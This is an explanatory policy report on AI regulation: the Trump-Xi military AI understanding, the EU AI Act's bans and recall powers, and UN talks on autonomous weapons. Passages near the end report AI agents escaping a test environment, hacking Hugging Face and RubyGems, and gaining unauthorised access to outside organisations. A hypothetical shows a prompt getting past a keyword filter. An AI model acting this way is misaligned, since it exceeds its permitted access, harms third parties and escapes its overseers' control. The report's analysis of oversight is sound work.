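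Checking compliance would be difficult on either reading, because a drone that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't can differ only in a software setting. Nine days after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### Restraint and rivalry in the same week

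Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. In the same interview, Bessent argued that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction between the restrictions and the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition".

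That separation probably made the understanding easier to reach, but it also limits its value as a precedent for frontier models. The chip restrictions are costly and limit frontier AI development, but the United States imposed them on its rival, not on itself. Huxiu reported that chips were not up for negotiation in September either, and remarked that an accident hotline deals with crashes, not with the race.

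The two presidents also talk about AI rules very differently. Xi told Trump in Washington that both countries should ensure "that the development of AI is always under human control". *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Trump had said earlier that month, "Whoever wins with AI wins", and played down any need to slow down. The headline of *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) also described Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. An informal understanding with Beijing fits Trump's position because it creates no international body and no rule a court could apply. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, governments were also meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, where any agreement would involve many more states.

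Xi's language is more favourable to limits, but it has not yet required much of China. "Human control" can mean a ban on autonomous attacks, or only that the Communist Party should remain in charge of the technology. Chinese commentators also link AI safety to access to foreign technology. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) called for shared risk assessment and agreed boundaries on how AI is applied, and also criticised technology and trade barriers. A Chinese government that wants American chips has a reason to present itself as the more responsible partner, whatever its leaders believe about AI's dangers.

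Analysts in both countries saw the September agreements as a beginning but disagreed about how significant it was. Chinese state television called the incident channel an important breakthrough. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, but reported that analysts valued the working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared how much AI matters to global competition. She thought this made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

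Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters, in its report on Bessent's interview, expects them to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. If both governments published an identically worded sentence on military AI, it would settle whether China accepts Bessent's account, even if "major" and "involved" remained undefined.

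## The European Union's list of prohibited AI practices

The European Union's limits on AI are in a published law backed by fines, unlike the Shenzhen understanding, which rests on a television interview. Article 5 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) forbids eight practices. It applies to public bodies and private companies, including foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there.

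### Eight practices and three forbidden acts

For most of the practices, the Act separately prohibits placing a system on the market (making it available in the EU for the first time), putting it into service (supplying it to its first user or starting to run it in-house), and using it. The exception is live biometric identification by police, where the Act prohibits only the use and a company may still sell the equipment.

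| Practice | When the ban applies | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation or deception | The system distorts people's decisions in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to | Advertising and medical treatment that comply with other laws |
| Exploiting vulnerability | The system takes advantage of age, disability or a social or economic situation, with the same kind of distortion and harm | Persuasion unlikely to cause significant harm |
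| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personality leads to treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or unrelated to where the data came from | Evaluation for a specific lawful purpose, such as credit scoring |
| Predicting individual crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime |
| Scraping faces | The system builds a facial recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Targeted collection, subject to data-protection law |
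| Emotion recognition | The person is at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Biometric categorisation | The system infers an individual's race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from bodily data | Labelling of lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification | Police use it in a public place | Three purposes, with authorisation |

A practice is illegal only if it meets every condition of the relevant ban. An employer may not use emotion-recognition software with a camera to judge whether staff are bored, but a shop may use the same software on its customers. An employer may still monitor emotions for safety. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of checking how tired a pilot is.

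The Act forbids sale as well as use, so it goes a little further than a ban on use alone. A company may not market a program designed to score citizens, even if no customer has run it yet. But the program is illegal because of its purpose rather than its ability, and the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that developers may therefore experiment in the laboratory with techniques that would count as manipulative in a consumer product. A European company may also build a banned system and sell it only abroad, provided that nobody uses its output in the EU.

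### When persuasion becomes illegal manipulation

Suppose an online broker's chatbot invents past returns and persuades a retired customer to put her savings into a risky fund. To show that the broker broke the ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to establish that:

1. the broker supplied or used an AI system;
2. the system used a subliminal technique, such as an image too brief to notice, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one;
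3. the technique appreciably impaired the customer's ability to make an informed decision;
4. she made a decision that she would not otherwise have made;
5. the decision caused significant harm to her or someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

The invented returns are deceptive, and losing most of her savings would be significant harm. If a shop's chatbot falsely tells a customer that only one pair of shoes is left, and she pays €40 for shoes she would not otherwise have bought, the harm is too small for the ban to apply. The shop may still have broken EU consumer law, which forbids unfair commercial practices whether or not they involve AI.

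The ban can apply even if the broker did not want to hurt anyone, because it covers systems that have the effect of distorting decisions as well as those designed to do so. But it also uses the word "purposefully", and a chatbot trained to maximise sales might learn to lie without anybody planning it. The broker could then argue that the deception was not purposeful. The European Commission leans the other way in its guidelines, which make providers responsible for systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

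The hardest element to prove may be that the deception changed a customer's decision. Suppose 1,000 people talk to an honest version of the chatbot and 40 invest, while another 1,000 talk to the deceptive version and 70 invest. The deception probably accounts for about 30 of those 70 investments, but nobody can tell which 30. A regulator might still be able to rely on such figures, because the ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, but it would probably need the company's test data.

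### Live identification by police

Remote biometric identification systems recognise people by comparing their faces, gaits or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. A passport gate does not count, because it only confirms that travellers are who they claim to be. The ban applies when police, or someone acting for them, identify people in real time in a physical place open to the public, whoever owns it. The AI Act defines "real-time" to include short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment before running a search. A supermarket using the technology to look for shoplifters on its own behalf falls outside this ban, although data-protection regulators have prohibited some private uses.

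Police may use live identification for three purposes:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify a suspect in a serious crime.

For the third purpose, the crime must be on a list of 16 categories, including terrorism, murder, environmental crime and sabotage. It must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

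Police cannot rely on these exceptions until their country has passed a law allowing them to. A country may allow all three purposes, some or none. The police force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. The permission must limit the search in time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, police can start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must also notify two regulators of each use. They may not make a decision that harms a person's legal position based solely on the system's output.

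These safeguards limit the number of searches but not the number of people each search scans. To find one kidnapper among 50,000 passengers at a railway station, the software has to check every face the cameras capture. If it wrongly matches one innocent face in 1,000, it will flag about 50 innocent people.

The ban also has gaps. Ireland and Denmark are not bound by it because they have opt-outs from EU rules on police cooperation. Police elsewhere may record a crowd and search the footage the next day. The Act treats such searches as high-risk, which subjects them to extra requirements. The EU has postponed those requirements until December 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

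### What governments refused to give up

The final rule on live identification is closer to the Commission's original proposal than to what the European Parliament wanted. The Commission had considered banning facial recognition in public places for three to five years, according to a draft leaked in early 2020, but it dropped the idea. Its April 2021 proposal banned live identification by police, with three exceptions much like the final ones. Two months later, the EU's data-protection authorities called for a general ban on recognising people in public places. National governments instead widened the exceptions in their joint position of December 2022 to include threats to critical infrastructure.

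In June 2023 the Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, which covered private users and had no exceptions for police. Negotiators reached a compromise that December after three days of talks, and the Parliament passed the law in March 2024. The Parliament had given up the full ban, although the headline of Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* made the result sound like a victory for it. It did obtain tighter conditions than the Commission had proposed. For example, police could use the technology to search for a suspect only if the crime carried a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three, and a shorter list of crimes replaced the 32 offences in the EU's arrest-warrant rules.

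Police and border authorities also benefited from other changes made in the negotiations. The Parliament had wanted to stop them from using emotion recognition, but the final ban covers only workplaces and education. The Act lists AI polygraphs and similar tools for police and migration authorities as high-risk systems, which are lawful if other laws permit them, so a border guard may be able to use AI to judge whether an asylum seeker is lying. The ban on predicting crime also became narrower. It applies only to predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality, so police can avoid it by combining a profile with other relevant evidence.

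Governments thus accepted limits on employers and software companies more readily than on their own police. They still gave something up, because a police chief cannot legally use cameras to identify everyone who crosses a city square every day. That is a deeper commitment than the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons, which required neither country to change its plans. But even this much required a directly elected parliament with the power to block the whole law. International negotiations on frontier AI would have no equivalent of that parliament, and some of the governments taking part would want the best models for their own armed forces and intelligence services.

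### The national-security exclusion

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the whole Act if they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the organisation, so it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. If an army lends its surveillance software to the police, even temporarily, the police use comes under the Act. A company that sells one product to both police and intelligence agencies must make it comply, but the intelligence agencies may still use it for national security without following the Act.

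The border between policing and national security is especially unclear in cases of terrorism, which the Court of Justice includes in its definition of national security. Suppose the police and an intelligence agency are looking for the same suspected terrorist at a railway station. The police need a judge's permission, a registered system and a national law that allows live identification. The intelligence agency needs none of these under the Act, although national law or human-rights law may restrict it. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that an intelligence agency may use live identification to gather intelligence, and may have a private operator do it. A government may therefore be able to avoid the ban by sending the intelligence agency instead of the police.

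Lawmakers had a legal reason for the exclusion. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, so a ban that covered intelligence agencies might not have survived in court. The Court of Justice has ruled that a government cannot escape EU law merely by labelling a measure as national security, so judges can catch some abuses. But once a court accepts that the purpose really is national security, none of the Act applies. The Act does cover the EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex. However, Statewatch's *Cop out*, a critical report on the Act's security exemptions, warns that the EU is building infrastructure for "security AI" out of public view.

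The law's exclusion of defence and intelligence weakens the bans as precedents more than any single exception for the police does. States would probably be most reluctant to limit frontier AI in these areas, and the EU's bans provide no evidence that they would accept limits there, because the law doesn't cover them.

### What the bans require of general-purpose systems

A frontier model can carry out several of the banned practices if a user asks it to. For instance, it could rank welfare claimants by personality or guess a worker's mood from a recording. The Commission addressed this problem in guidelines it published on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show companies and national regulators how the Commission interprets the law.

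The bans apply to general-purpose systems as well as to those built for one task. The European Commission divides responsibility between the provider and the user. Providers should not release a system that is reasonably likely to engage in a prohibited practice or to be directly used for one. They should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and forbid the banned uses in their terms. Users must not bypass the safeguards. The provider of a chatbot that might manipulate people could take precautions that include safer design, technical restrictions and clear information for users.

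Providers can do less about practices that are illegal only in a particular setting. A company whose model recognises emotions may not know whether a customer is using it in an office or a hospital. The Commission accepts that such a provider may have to rely mainly on its terms of use and instructions. A provider that learns a customer is breaking the rules should act, but it should not monitor everything its customers do.

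This interpretation brings the 2024 list closer to a limit on how systems behave. A developer might have to redesign a manipulative chatbot before release, even if every customer had promised to use it properly. But the developer does not have to remove an ability that somebody could misuse, so a model that could help an employer read emotions, or a government score its citizens, can remain on the market. Precautions only have to be proportionate. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

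### Fines and enforcement

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The bans applied from 2 February 2025, but the rules on fines applied only from 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name the authorities that would enforce the bans. In the six months between those two dates, people could try to rely on the bans in civil courts.

The maximum fine for breaking a ban is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €3.5 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever amount is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities. Because the ban on live identification applies only to police and those acting for them, a breach might bring no fine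 in some countries.

National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of ordinary products, enforce most of the bans. Several governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Italy gave the task to its national cybersecurity agency in a law passed that September. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, has published guidance for companies. *Prohibited practices* stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

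No regulator appears to have announced a fine for any of the eight practices by early December 2026. Companies may have abandoned the practices, few may ever have engaged in them, or regulators may have hardly looked. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authorities, but this works best when victims can see what is happening. Workers may notice a camera that judges their mood, or hear about it from colleagues, while a person refused a benefit because of a hidden score may never find out. Regulators depend largely on police to report their own live identification searches.

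The best-known European investigations into AI in 2026 concerned sexualised images, such as those users made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The Commission and regulators in Ireland and Britain opened formal investigations, according to Paul, Weiss. The investigations relied on online platform and data protection laws, not on Article 5. The original list did not specifically cover such images, but the EU has since added a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

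Hungary posed a harder test in March 2025, when its parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attending a banned march was a petty offence, not one of the serious crimes for which the Act allows live identification. Civil-liberties groups argued that the law violated Article 5. Whether it did depends partly on how quickly the police run their searches, because they could claim that comparing photographs after the march is not live identification. Even if it did, a fine would be of little use against a government that decides whether its own police can be fined. The Commission could take Hungary to the Court of Justice, but such cases often take years.

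### Whether the bans cost anyone anything

Critics can argue that much of the EU's list is a shallow commitment because it mostly bans things that few European companies were doing. No large company was openly selling subliminal persuasion, and no European government was planning to give each citizen a single score for good behaviour. Industry's reaction gives this argument some support. When negotiators reached their compromise in December 2023, industry groups complained about heavy compliance burdens, according to Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. Those burdens fall mainly on systems that remain legal.

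However, some of the prohibited practices had already been used. Clearview AI, an American company, had scraped billions of photographs from the internet and sold access to police forces. The Dutch government had used a system called SyRI to look for likely welfare fraud by combining data about residents of poor neighbourhoods. Software companies were selling tools that claimed to detect emotions in job interviews and customer-service calls. The bans closed part of that market.

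In some of these cases, the bans added little. Data-protection regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had already fined Clearview before the ban on scraping took effect, and a Dutch court had stopped SyRI in 2020 on human-rights grounds. HireVue, an American recruitment company, dropped facial analysis from its video interviews in 2021 after criticism. The Act made the law clearer and the penalties larger, but much of the pressure on these practices came from existing law and criticism.

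A better defence of the list is that governments should ban a practice before companies have invested in it. At that stage few people stand to lose money, so there is less lobbying against the ban. The same reasoning would favour prohibiting dangerous AI capabilities that nobody has yet developed. But it applies less well to frontier models than to social scoring, because developers have already invested heavily in making their models generally more capable.

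### Social scoring at UNESCO and the Council of Europe

China also accepted a limit on social scoring when it and UNESCO's other members adopted the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The recommendation does not define social scoring, so China could support it without giving up its social credit system, the official records and blacklists it uses to encourage people and companies to obey the law. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

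The European ban on social scoring specifies when a score becomes illegal, for example when it leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data was collected. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered only scoring by or for public authorities, but the final version also covers private companies.

Precision can also narrow a ban. The Act covers only AI systems, and it excludes software that simply follows rules written by people. One of China's best-known blacklists stops people who defy court orders to pay their debts from buying tickets for flights and high-speed trains. This looks like punishment in an unrelated setting, and many Europeans regard it as social scoring. The stricter European ban would still not apply if officials compiled the blacklist with such rule-based software.

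Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the non-binding recommendations most regulators have produced, but the EU's rules apply to a single bloc.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, tried to combine legal force with wider membership in its 2024 convention on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it. The convention requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but does not itself ban any use. A government that considers a ban on social scoring and decides against it has met this obligation. Parties do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope.

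## Where EU law reaches systems and models

The AI Act's eight original prohibitions mostly depend on a system's purpose or how somebody uses it. Two other parts of the Act come closer to limiting AI because of what it can do. A ban on image generators that lack adequate safeguards against making sexual images of real people or of children has applied since 2 December 2026. The Act's rules for general-purpose models also allow the European Commission to take a model off the EU market.

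### Two ways to break the ban on sexual imagery

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added the ban to the Act. The ban covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material.

A provider can break the ban in two ways. The first is to release a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. One example is a "nudification" app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. A company may still sell a tool for making intimate images with consent, but according to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles), it should have a reliable way to collect and prove that consent.

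The second way is to release a system built for something else without protecting it properly. A regulator would have to establish that:

- the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome;
- a user can obtain it without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent such output and to correct misuse.

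Users break the ban only if they set out to make prohibited material. Someone who makes landscapes with an image generator that has poor safeguards does not break it, and neither does someone who gets a prohibited image by accident.

For providers, the second route depends on how they built the system. The regulator can examine the training data, what the system produces when asked, and the filters around it. It does not need to know what the provider intended or wait until somebody has been harmed. The recitals list safeguards that include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, screening requests and checking outputs. Engineers make most of these choices before release, so a provider can be in breach as soon as it releases the system.

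The second route is therefore a conditional, system-based prohibition. Under the recitals, it should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to make such images. However, they may not release a system that has this ability but lacks the safeguards. The Commission had already asked for something similar under the original bans in its 2025 guidelines, but this requirement is in the law itself.

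### The same image generator with weak and strong filters

Suppose a company releases a general image generator that can edit photographs, and its only safeguard is a list of forbidden words, such as "nude". A tester uploads a picture of a colleague and asks for the same person in a swimsuit made of clear glass. In 70 of 100 attempts, the generator returns a prohibited image. The result is reproducible and takes no technical skill. A company that has followed the news could have foreseen it. The company has probably broken the ban by releasing the generator, even if it markets the product to advertising agencies and forbids sexual images in its terms of use.

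The company then removes sexual images from the training data, trains the model to refuse, and adds a second model that checks each picture before the user sees it. The tester now succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. When users report a loophole, the company closes it. The release is now probably lawful, even though the generator can still produce the image.

If users make a million such attempts a day, about 100 prohibited images will still get through. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" them. The recitals are more lenient, accepting safeguards that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Neither sets a maximum failure rate, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether 100 images a day is too many.

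Generators that anyone can download are harder to judge. A user can remove the second model that checks the pictures by deleting a few lines of code, which is hardly a significant modification. Retraining the generator on thousands of pornographic images probably is one. Attaching a small add-on file that someone else has trained, which any user can do, falls between the two.

AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin advocacy group, warned in April that a ban could affect open-source AI more than intended. It wanted the ban to cover only systems whose providers neither implement adequate safeguards nor correct misuse. The final text is close to that proposal. The recitals also allow regulators to consider how a provider released a system, including as open source, when they judge whether the provider has done enough to correct misuse.

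Another possible gap is that the ban applies only to AI systems. A developer that publishes a model without a user interface could argue that it has released no system, and that whoever builds an app around the model is responsible.

### How the ban passed

The EU ban on AI nudification tools was not in the Commission's original proposal of 19 November 2025, which aimed to simplify the AI Act. Early in 2026, Grok users generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. The scandal was so prominent that national governments called the ban the "Grok amendment", according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

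The European Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March and reached a provisional deal with national governments on 7 May. It approved the final text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The governments approved it in the Council on 29 June, and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed the law on 8 July. The process took less than eight months, compared with more than three years for the original AI Act.

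The same law delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. It gave stand-alone systems 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, until 2 August 2028. Legislators said the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. Her colleague Michael McNamara said he was proud Parliament had fought for the ban.

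Parliament therefore approved a new prohibition and a delay to much broader obligations in a single vote, so the vote is weak evidence that legislators want to restrict AI. Banning nudification apps was politically easy, because hardly any reputable company sells them. The second route has more drawbacks, because filters strict enough to stop almost every prohibited image will also refuse some legitimate requests from artists, doctors and clothing shops. But most large developers already filtered sexual images of real people, so the added burden falls mainly on companies that had chosen not to.

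Sexual imagery is also easier to test for than most of the dangers that worry advocates of frontier limits. A tester can usually tell from a picture whether it breaks the rule, but to assess a model's instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, the tester would have to know whether they work. Testing for child abuse material still creates a legal problem, because producing it is normally a crime. The recitals address this by protecting legitimate safety testing where national law provides a defence.

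Enforcement is uneven so far. A week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it. The Brussels Times reported that Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law. These gaps may matter less for Grok than for small apps. The 2026 regulation gives the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, authority over systems that run on a model from the provider's own corporate group, and over systems embedded in very large online platforms. Grok appears to meet both conditions. National regulators would mostly be responsible for supervising the makers of dedicated nudification apps, which often use other companies' models.

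### Duties for the largest models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems, and its strictest rules for models apply to those it classes as posing a systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect, for example, public health or security across the EU, and could spread widely through the products built on those models.

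The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Engineers commonly estimate this figure as six times the number of parameters in the model times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion would raise the estimate to 1.8 × 10^25, above the threshold.

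A model can legally cross the threshold, but its provider must notify the Commission. The provider may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class if it is capable enough. This power is useful because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computation.

Article 55 gives providers of these models four main duties: to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would; to assess and mitigate systemic risks; to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and to protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion. None of these duties prohibits a model from having a particular ability. A model that can find unknown flaws in a bank's software, or help a chemist make a nerve agent, could still be lawful if its provider has dealt adequately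 with the risk.

The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, leaves most of that decision to the provider. Its safety chapter covers four risks in particular:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over a model;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

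For each risk, the provider defines levels, mainly by what a model can do, and explains which levels it considers acceptable and why. It then tests the model and promises to continue only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. Companies made similar promises at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, but here a regulator can examine the result.

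Two careful providers could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same model. Suppose tests show that it raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory procedure by 15 percentage points. A provider with a limit of 10 points could not release the model without further safeguards, while one with a limit of 25 could. The second provider would have to justify its limit to the AI Office, which might reject the reasoning, but the code contains no common figure to settle the argument.

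The code is more specific about who inside the company is responsible. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The people in these four roles must have enough money, staff, information and computing power. These rules make it harder for a company to release a dangerous model through carelessness, but they have less effect if its managers have looked at the risk and decided to accept it.

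Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. The 2026 regulation removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a formal legal act, and its recitals confirm that following a code does not create a presumption of compliance with the law.

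### The power to recall a model

Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before taking such a step, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider, which can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

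A provider that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it refuses access to a model or gives the Commission misleading information. The 3% cap is less than half the percentage cap for breaking one of the Act's prohibitions, including the new one on sexual imagery.

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests for information to model providers. More than 30 companies received one, according to Cornelißen. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who could be valuable because much of what matters happens inside companies.

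By then, AI agents had caused several incidents outside their developers' systems. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software for programmers. The same day, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned providers "to get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

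The incidents also tested the duty to report. OpenAI filed a report about the wiki, but a Commission spokesman confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that it filed none about RubyGems. The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents, but Euractiv notes that it is not entirely clear how serious they must be. A company can use that uncertainty to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, at least until the Commission or a court clarifies the threshold.

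In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

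Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape from a test, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) also reported that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The companies could rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. That reply is more persuasive for a model already on sale than for one that no customer has used.

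As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable and advises companies that depend on one model to practise switching to another.

### Whether a recall power is a conditional ban

The table compares the recall power with the two parts of the ban on sexual imagery.

| | System made for prohibited images | General system that can produce them | Model with systemic risk |
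|---|---|---|---|
| Is release lawful? | No | Only with adequate safeguards | Yes, if the provider meets its duties |
| Who draws the line? | Legislators | Legislators, in general terms | The provider first, then the Commission |
| What can the provider keep? | The ability, but not the product | The ability, with safeguards | The ability, unless the Commission intervenes |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

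There is a good argument that the rules for models already amount to a conditional ban. A provider that releases a model without mitigating its systemic risks breaks the law, and the Commission can then remove the model from a market of about 450 million people. The rules can work without a recall, because a developer that expects one may add safeguards or delay the release.

However, under a conditional ban, people normally know in advance which condition makes an action illegal. The rule on general image generators works this way, if vaguely, because a provider knows which images it must prevent. The recall power has no equivalent list of forbidden abilities or results. The Commission may use the power where "necessary and appropriate", so it could let a very dangerous model stay on sale because the provider has promised to improve it.

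A company cannot sell a new drug in the EU until regulators approve it, so the drug stays off the market if they are slow or undecided. An AI model needs no such approval and stays on sale until the Commission acts. The recall power is therefore better understood as authority to ban one model at a time, after the Commission has found a problem.

The effect of this authority depends on whether the Commission can find problems and is willing to act on them. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, far fewer than a frontier developer employs. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which gives the Commission another source of expertise.

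It is harder to judge whether the EU would be willing to order a recall. Most of the companies at risk are American, so a recall could start a dispute with the US government. European businesses that had built products on the model would also lose access to it, while their competitors elsewhere kept using it. So far, the EU has accepted this sacrifice only as a possibility.

A recall would also work much better on a model that the provider runs on its own computers, because the provider can cut off European customers within hours. If the provider has published the model for download, copies will remain on other people's machines, and a recall could do little more than stop official distribution. Even a successful recall would apply only in the EU. The provider could go on developing the model in California and selling it elsewhere, and an agent that escaped from a test in California could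 still break into a European company's computers.

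## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. Governments have been discussing limits on one kind of military AI, autonomous weapons, at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. On 4 September 2026 they agreed on the elements of a possible international instrument. On 21 November they gave a group of experts two more years to develop it, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

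### A convention that any party can block

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. According to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), the parties have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. They did add a protocol in 2003, but it mainly concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

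The convention's 128 parties, which include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that none would object would be only about 28%. Real governments influence one another, but the calculation shows why the texts that pass tend to require little of any party.

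A state that dislikes a protocol can decline to ratify it and, because decisions require consensus, can also block other states from adopting it. States that want a rule can negotiate it elsewhere, as they did to ban landmines, but the main military powers may then not take part.

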